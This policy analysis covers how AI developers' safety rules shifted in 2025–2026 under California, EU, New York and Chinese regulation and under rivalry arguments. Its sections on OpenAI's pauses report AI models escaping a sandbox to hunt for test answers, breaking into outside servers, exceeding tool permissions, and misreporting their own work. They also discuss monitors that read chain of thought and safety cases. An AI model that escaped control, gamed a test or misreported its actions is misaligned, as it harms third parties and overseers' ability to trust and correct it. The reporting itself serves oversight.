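SB 53 adds a few duties that are harder to satisfy through careful drafting. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its own models. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar framework duties on developers from January 2027 and give them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

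The EU code requires a company's framework to describe whether, and by what process, input from governments and other outsiders influences the decision to develop or release a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A full description would help anyone judge why a company acted. But the requirement covers decisions about models, not changes to the company's rules, and the AI Office may see more of the description than the public does.

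### Legal documents beside voluntary ones

OpenAI responded to both regimes with a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a longer one the company keeps for the EU. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The only government input the new framework mentions is feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies, which OpenAI considers "where appropriate".

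The clearest sign of legal influence is the return of persuasion in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators. That document covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and still leaves it out. The EU code names harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. SB 53 cannot explain why OpenAI included it, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, and models that evade control.

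The added text on manipulation is thin. OpenAI sets three tiers of danger, with examples, for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, because an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time. This approach also means that the EU code changed OpenAI's written policy on manipulation more than its practice.

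Having two documents also affects which promises are enforceable. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a model with Critical abilities until it has specified safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework, so SB 53 probably doesn't require the company to keep it. The clause that allows weaker safeguards after a rival's careless release is also missing from the Frontier Governance Framework. A company with two such documents has a reason to put its firm promises in the one where breaking them carries no penalty. The law's ban on misleading statements limits that tactic because it applies to anything the company says about catastrophic risk, in any document.

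Anthropic also kept its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect.

### Meta's refusal and the EU's postponement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The code does contain details that the Act lacks, such as a requirement that signatories estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier they have reached so far. But the purpose of a code is to turn general duties into specific ones. The independent experts who led the drafting also revised it several times in response to comments from companies and others.

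The refusal had little effect on Meta at first, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 Meta has had to be ready to show by its own methods that it complies. OpenAI also sells in Europe and faces the same Act, but it accepted the detailed set of promises that Meta declined. The law allowed either choice, so the signatories' decision was partly due to their own preferences, or to the safety of doing what the regulator had already approved.

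Meanwhile, companies were pressing European lawmakers to relax other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties for standalone systems would otherwise have begun six days after the amendment took effect.

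The case for delay rested largely on competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report to the Commission that European regulation was holding back innovative companies. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission also gave the practical reason that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Digital-rights groups replied that people rejected for jobs or loans by AI systems would wait longer for protection. The late standards could justify a short delay even for someone who rejects the competitiveness argument, but they do not show that the rules themselves were too strict.

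The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and it clarified the AI Office's powers to enforce them. European industry's pressure therefore weakened the rules for particular uses of AI but left the pressure on developers' safety frameworks in place. How much developers feel it will depend on the AI Office's resources. The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, warning that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments in the most advanced models.

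### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software) during a security test. According to Faegre Drinker, they found previously unknown software flaws and used stolen passwords to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test because it expected the models to stay inside the sandbox.

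OpenAI reacted at once by stopping its advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Then, on 7 August, it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced what followed:

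- OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run remained on hold.
- Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, and no single failure should open a path to the internet.
- Automated monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model of Sol's ability or higher uses tools. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

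OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

Part of this tightening followed from an earlier commitment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra on preliminary evidence that the model had reached that level. This is some of the best evidence that an if-then commitment can influence conduct, but it is not conclusive. The first restrictions came before the finding about Astra, and OpenAI cited both the break-in and the finding as its reasons. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

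Some of the new monitoring tools read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this text is not always an accurate account of what a model is doing. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in this text.

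### A second escape, safety cases and a shelved model

The new controls failed within weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found flaws in almost all of the few services, such as logging and authentication, that OpenAI had left connected after the July incident.

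On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further requirement, that a developer should produce safety case documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI called a rigorous safety case "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that engineers cannot fully predict.

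The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜 gives the internal procedure:

1. The training team writes the case, covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
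4. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a fresh security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

The leader of a training run is also judged on its safety case in performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to be careful when they are under pressure to finish quickly. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the leaders who judge the case also want the model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By 18 November the company had extended its checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its public release.

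OpenAI also shelved a model in September. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Altman played down the decision on television, calling it part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations may be right, since a model that misreports its own work is a safety problem and also a poor product. Shelving it is therefore weaker evidence than the pauses that OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices.

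In all these cases OpenAI's conduct became stricter before its formal policy did. OpenAI introduced the pauses first, then published guidelines in blog posts, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Comparing versions of its Preparedness Framework would not have revealed this tightening. By contrast, most of the changes to military rules in 2024 and 2025 were easier to see in published text than in conduct.

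### Investigations and lawsuits

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into the break-in, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

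The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that rest on general laws against public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. SB 53 fits the break-in poorly. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but three of the four kinds it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the definition excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether models that escaped a security test had deceived anyone.

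Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reported on 30 July that a review of more than 141,000 test runs found that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Those incidents were different in kind, however, because OpenAI's models broke out of their environment by themselves, whereas a setup error had given Claude live internet access although it had been told that it was in a closed simulation. Claude then got into the systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

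At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and vulnerable adults. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A subpoena can force a company to hand over emails and internal drafts, so these investigations may reveal more about why developers changed their rules.

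### Incidents, regulators or staff

Bonta issued his subpoena after OpenAI's first pause and sued after its second, so neither step could have caused the pause that came before it. OpenAI's leaders may have expected investigations from the day they disclosed the break-in, which would have given them good reason to look careful, but they would have expected those investigations only because of the incident.

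The incidents are the best-supported cause. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the July escape and paused training again after the September one. Its explanation is also fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company, which had to admit that its isolation had failed, its monitoring had gaps and its repairs had not been enough. The comparison with Anthropic suggests that the kind of incident mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents, according to InfoCom.

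Government pressure probably had most influence on outside scrutiny. In November OpenAI gave four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems. It wrote that this work also supported its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. The accord is more likely to have determined the timing and breadth of the access than to have prompted the idea, since OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years and the accord has no legal force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but OpenAI's statement that the work "also" supported its commitments does not go that far.

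Staff influenced the decision to shelve the model through the company's own procedures, not by protest. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra were doing the job management had given them, unlike the Google employees who had to organise against their management to oppose Maven in 2018. No public evidence shows that staff pressure contributed to the two pauses, though it may have.

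### Adding rules during a race

OpenAI tightened its rules despite intense competition and commercial reasons not to. The race model cannot explain this because its only accident is the final disaster, so teams never learn from smaller ones. The break-in showed OpenAI, early and publicly, that carelessness could lead to lawsuits, embarrassment and the theft of another company's data. In the game between Arden and Birk, such an incident lowers the profit from loose rules. If that profit falls far enough, strict rules are the better choice whatever the rival does.

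In his complaint, Bonta traces the break-in to competition, blaming a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development above safety. If he is right, competition led the company to take too little care, and the consequences then made it more careful. OpenAI has not accepted that account.

The pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage, as its leaders have complained, but the disadvantage was limited. Axios noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses and shelved the successor less than a month later. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI could easily skip a version. He pointed out that the decision left Anthropic with a clear lead, and urged Anthropic to hold back its own next large models in return.

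After the incidents, OpenAI began asking governments to impose binding rules on all AI developers. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. A week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body to test advanced models. He argued that the US government's emergency restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed the need for predictable procedures. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

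Until such rules exist, OpenAI can loosen its new restrictions as freely as it adopted them. If a court grants the order Bonta has requested, some of those restrictions could become legal obligations that OpenAI cannot drop when a rival pulls ahead.

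## How the Chinese state shapes its developers' policies

The Chinese government can order a developer to change a model and can refuse to let the company release it. California, by contrast, has to persuade a court before it can make OpenAI change its practices, and in the American cases a company could turn down an official's demand or sue over it. But Chinese developers also make major decisions that no published rule dictates, such as whether to let anyone download their models.

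### The 2023 rules, step by step

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices the country's internet. Its rules for chatbots and image generators are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They extend an older system in which internet companies must remove forbidden content themselves and the CAC fines or closes those that fail. As Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rules, a developer has to:

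1. make sure that its training data is lawful;
2. pass a security assessment before launch, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people;
3. register its algorithm with the CAC;
4. screen out illegal content after launch, and retrain the model to prevent more of it.

Article 4 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing anything that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Developers have to guess what counts as harming the nation's image, and a wrong guess can bring penalties under the country's cybersecurity and data laws.

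In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. CEIAS puts the total by November 2025 at 611 services and 306 apps. The rules are still interim. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature has put a general AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but nobody has published an official draft.

### From the rules to a model's answers

Developers can apply the content rules at three stages. Before training, they remove forbidden material from the data, partly with lists of keywords. During training, they teach the model to refuse. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC requires between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once the service is running, separate filters can block a question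 or an answer even if the model does not refuse.

Pan and Xu measured the result by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10 percent of the time, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, DeepSeek 36 percent and BaiChuan 60 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

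Censored training data might explain the refusals even without an order from the CAC, because censors have been removing politically sensitive material from the Chinese internet for decades. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The models refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against explanations such as weaker technology or different customers. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the rules took effect. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

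Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested models on 216 requests for help with lawful political activity. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the place names and the word for the government, with one version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China than the other two. They also refused requests for help mobilising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. Earlier research found that China's social media censorship similarly leaves up much criticism but suppresses posts that could help people act together.

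The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify them. A company that mainly fears punishment for allowing too much has a reason to refuse more than the state would.

Comparing the two countries' models directly gives weaker results. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large, and the difference vanished when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. In tests by the Oversight Board, reported by Fortune (2026), American models also sometimes behaved as if authoritarian countries' speech restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

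The best evidence that official pressure caused changes comes from the CAC itself. In a public report on an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, the agency said that BaiChuan had adopted strict standards for collecting web data and that 360 and DeepInsight had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content. This is more direct than the evidence for most of the American changes, where outsiders have had to infer the effect of official pressure from dates and announcements.

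### Safety promises and the cuts to hacking skills

Chinese developers have dealt with the dangers covered by Western safety frameworks, such as AI-assisted weapons, partly through voluntary commitments. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by government ministries. They promised to have testers attack their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments resemble those that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. One Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.AI), also signed the Seoul text.

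The commitments did not soon lead to published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek and Alibaba had none. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a Chinese framework with danger thresholds that July. The commitments borrowed from a Western model and had an official sponsor in China, but the companies did not include specific thresholds that outsiders could check them against.

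Developers went further in the autumn of 2026, when several of them reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut these abilities from Hy4 before its November release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would improve attack skills from its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept data for defensive tasks. This kind of safeguard suits developers who give their models away, because a user who downloads a model can switch off the developer's filters but cannot easily restore a skill the model never learned.

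Three explanations are possible:

- **Domestic politics.** On 16 October the government proposed to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code, and in early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. A model without such skills is less likely to fall under the ban.
- **Foreign customers.** The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Developers who sell abroad have reason to worry about that reputation.
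- **Western practice.** Anthropic had already kept its Mythos model from general release. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said that models would soon be able to do real harm.

The timing fits the first explanation best but does not rule out the other two. Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the model in August, two months before the proposal. But officials had been discussing export limits with Z.AI and other companies since June, so Z.AI may have expected the proposal. The voluntary steps and the proposed law also have similar aims, which makes it hard to tell whether a company was being cautious by its own choice or complying in advance.

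### Why Chinese developers gave their models away

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this was a strategy for companies behind the leaders. They gave up revenue by publishing their weights and designs, but gained trust, worldwide use and name recognition.

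Rivalry with the United States may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, because it limits their access to chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as short of computing power. A company with too few chips cannot easily serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, those customers supply the hardware. They also do not have to send their data to China, which matters to buyers who distrust its government.

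The argument explains why openness suited Chinese companies, but it does not show that the chip controls caused it. Meta, which had no such shortage, also published the weights of its Llama models, and a newcomer with little reputation abroad might give its product away under any trade rules. Downloading a model also does not remove all suspicion. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Canadian developer Cohere accused one of Alibaba's open models of trying to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

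At least one company, Alibaba, has now partly reversed its policy of openness. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the model's weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships in the series. It charges developers $1.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they send to the model. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised to release smaller open versions soon.

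A wish for revenue would explain that decision, and so would a fear of misuse, since hackers like models that they can run and alter privately. A company that claims to match American rivals on coding also has less need to attract attention by giving away its best work. Chip controls explain the decision poorly, because they were in force before and after the change, and Moonshot, which faces the same controls, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

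### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among them.

The bans cover tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what the state classes as "core data". The licence requirement that matters most to developers applies to the weights, source code and design of any model that meets one of three conditions, as listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

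- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The first threshold is the same as in California's SB 53, and by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models over the parameter threshold. More will follow, since Alibaba has said it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company could also design a model to stay just under 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and counts factors such as usage and safety as well as performance.

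The draft exempts technology that is already public, whether through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption protects what developers have already published, but a new model above a threshold is not yet public when its developer decides to release it. For that case the ministries propose an automatic licence, which would let exports go ahead almost as soon as a company files. The route by which a model reaches foreigners therefore matters as much as the model:

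| How a model above a threshold reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| As weights that anyone can download | Automatic licence; exempt once public |

The controls were still a proposal when the comment period closed on 15 November, but one requirement took effect immediately. Anyone exporting a listed technology must register with the commerce ministry first, and those already exporting one must register too. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).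 Registration gives officials advance notice of such transfers but does not ban open release.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says that it targets no country. In its published answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it gives the risk of misuse by malicious groups as a main reason. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats the proposal as part of China's contest with Washington. The list's history supports that view, since Beijing added algorithms in 2020 after Donald Trump had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The new registration duty also covers changes of ownership, so it would apply to deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company, which Chinese authorities reversed. Safety alone could justify a ban on exporting attack tools,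 but a licence requirement for any model in the world's top ten is easier to explain as protection of a national asset.

Rivalry could therefore push Chinese policy toward or away from openness. While Chinese companies were behind, openness won them users with little strategic downside. As they catch up, the state has more to lose when anyone can copy their best work. The draft is meant to keep the benefits of openness, and it gives the state a way to withdraw it later.

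### What is commanded, what is negotiated and what outsiders can see

A Chinese developer cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot at home unless it follows the CAC's registration and content rules. Trump's order on "woke AI" also dealt with the politics of models' answers, but it covered only what federal agencies buy, so a developer that ignored it would lose only those sales.

Companies can still bargain over rules before officials write them. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's earlier rules on algorithms to a long process that involved academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies as well as officials. The commerce ministry says it consulted the main companies on the draft export controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported in July that the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and that the options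 ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The published draft is much milder than the harshest option, perhaps because the companies won a concession or because officials never seriously intended to adopt that option.

China's ministries published the draft rule, asked for comments and explained their reasons, so outsiders can read it more easily than the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI or Google. But the bargaining behind the rule has left no record comparable to the American dispute over military use, where lawsuits and information requests eventually exposed much of the bargaining. Researchers can test what a Chinese model refuses, but they cannot see the CAC's test questions or learn which refusals a company added on its own initiative. Alibaba launched its closed flagship the day after the comment period ended, and the public evidence cannot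 show whether officials were involved.

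## How developers themselves use the argument from rivalry

The American and Chinese governments both cite their rivalry to justify what they ask of AI developers, and developers cite it to governments. An American company can oppose a rule by arguing that it would help China, or support one by arguing that only that rule will keep China behind.

An early example had little to do with AI. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, prepared talking points for a US Senate hearing on the company's handling of personal data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes one that described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The warning may have been true, but it did not address the complaint that Facebook had too much power over its users.

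### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. Trump had already ordered that the plan aim for American dominance in AI, so officials had framed the issue as a contest before the companies responded. OpenAI (2025) opened its letter with a line from Trump's order and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic (2025) also endorsed American dominance, but the two companies made very different requests.

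| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Shield companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | No request |
| Testing for security risks | Voluntary | Build government capacity now; require tests if there is evidence of critical risks |
| Chip sales to China | Keep the controls and perhaps extend them | Extend them to the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market |
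| Chip sales to other countries | Admit more countries to the most trusted group and lift its caps | Lower the number of chips that middle-ranking countries can buy without review |
| Protection from spies | Share classified threat intelligence with developers | Share intelligence and write new security standards for AI data centres |

The first two rows show requests for lighter rules, and the rest mostly concern security. Google also wrote that "policy decisions will shape the outcome of the current global AI competition". Abiri quotes Google's request for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

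OpenAI argued against state laws on the grounds that they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The argument has some merit. California's SB 53, which came later, applies only above a training threshold that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by October 2026. But OpenAI supported its request by citing 781 state bills, and a bill places no burden on a company unless it passes. The burden of the laws that do pass also varies greatly, since publishing a safety framework takes far less effort than pausing a training run.

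The copyright argument has a larger gap. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers can use any data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is a reason to make sure that American companies can get the data, but it doesn't show that they should get it free, since they could pay for licences.

Even the security requests could benefit the companies commercially. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and both companies asked the government to buy AI faster.

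Officials were receptive to this argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) offers one explanation for such support, from international political economy. States often have an incentive to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, because the companies add to national power. If so, many officials already wanted the argument that the companies were making.

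### Abiri's three premises

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. In his account, the case for deregulation needs three premises:

1. A burst of speed from deregulation creates a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
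2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them brings a real gain in speed.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Suppose dropping a safety rule lengthens a country's lead by m months, each worth v to its security, but raises by p the chance of a disaster that does harm D. Dropping the rule is worthwhile only if m × v is greater than p × D. For example, if the rule shortens the lead by one month and the disaster would be as bad as losing 100 months of lead, the rule is worth keeping whenever it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

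Abiri's evidence on whether a lead can last is that the gap between the United States and China narrowed quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

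These figures probably overstate how equal the models had become, because two models that both score near the top of a test look alike even if one is much better at harder work. But the gap did narrow, and OpenAI wrote in its submission that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI concluded that the country could not risk burdensome rules, while Abiri concluded that speed could not gain anything lasting. Both conclusions follow from a narrow lead if OpenAI values a few months' advantage highly and Abiri does not.

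The best reply to Abiri is that a lead of a few months might be decisive. If an advanced system can speed up its own improvement, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued, a small lead could grow. Abiri answers that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave the countries that followed them a lasting advantage. But neither technology could improve itself, so the comparison doesn't answer Bostrom's point.

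Abiri is more convincing when he challenges the idea that Chinese developers face no rules. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies when China would obviously not do the same. But Baidu waited about six months for Ernie Bot's security assessment, which China's 2023 rules require. China also relaxed those rules before they took effect, dropping a plan to license every service in advance, which suggests that its officials worry about speed too.

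Abiri supports his claim that good rules can speed companies up mostly with evidence from other industries. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision won approval 40 percent faster, and a review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. He also cites IBM's report that data standards cut its clearance times by more than half, but IBM was describing its own internal practice, not a law. He concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

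His evidence refutes the claim that any rule cripples a company, but it does not show that strict rules for advanced AI would place little burden on developers. OpenAI's own monitoring takes up a good deal of computing power, and the company had to pause training twice in 2026. A rule that required such precautions would slow developers down, so the premise that rules slow them down is true of only some rules.

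Abiri argues that deregulation threatens security. In the near term, it removes tools against forged images and mass disinformation, such as labels that record where a file came from. In the medium term, it weakens checks on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the long term, it leads countries to rush into deploying systems they may be unable to recall.

The strongest argument against Abiri is that democracies must build the most powerful AI first, because an authoritarian state would use it for surveillance and control. On this view, a country should count preventing a rival's victory among the benefits of speed. Abiri replies that being first offers little protection if others can copy the result. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and intruders stole internal details from OpenAI the same year. His reply is good against someone who wants speed without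 security, but weaker against someone who wants fast development with strong security, which is roughly what Anthropic requested.

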